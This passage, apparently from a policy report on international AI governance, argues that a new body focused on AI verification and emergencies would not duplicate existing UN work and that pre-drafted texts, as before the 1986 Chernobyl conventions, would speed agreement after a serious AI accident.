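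Critics also fear that a new body would duplicate existing work. The ITU reports that the UN's catalogue of its AI projects grew from 406 in 2024 to 729 in 2025, and a group led by the ITU and UNESCO already coordinates work across more than 60 UN bodies. But a new body would duplicate little if it worked only on verification and emergencies, where the Future of Life Institute found no existing initiative.

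Governments may change their minds after a serious accident, and a prepared text would then save time. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two conventions, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping them respond. The negotiators could work from guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published on both subjects before the explosion.
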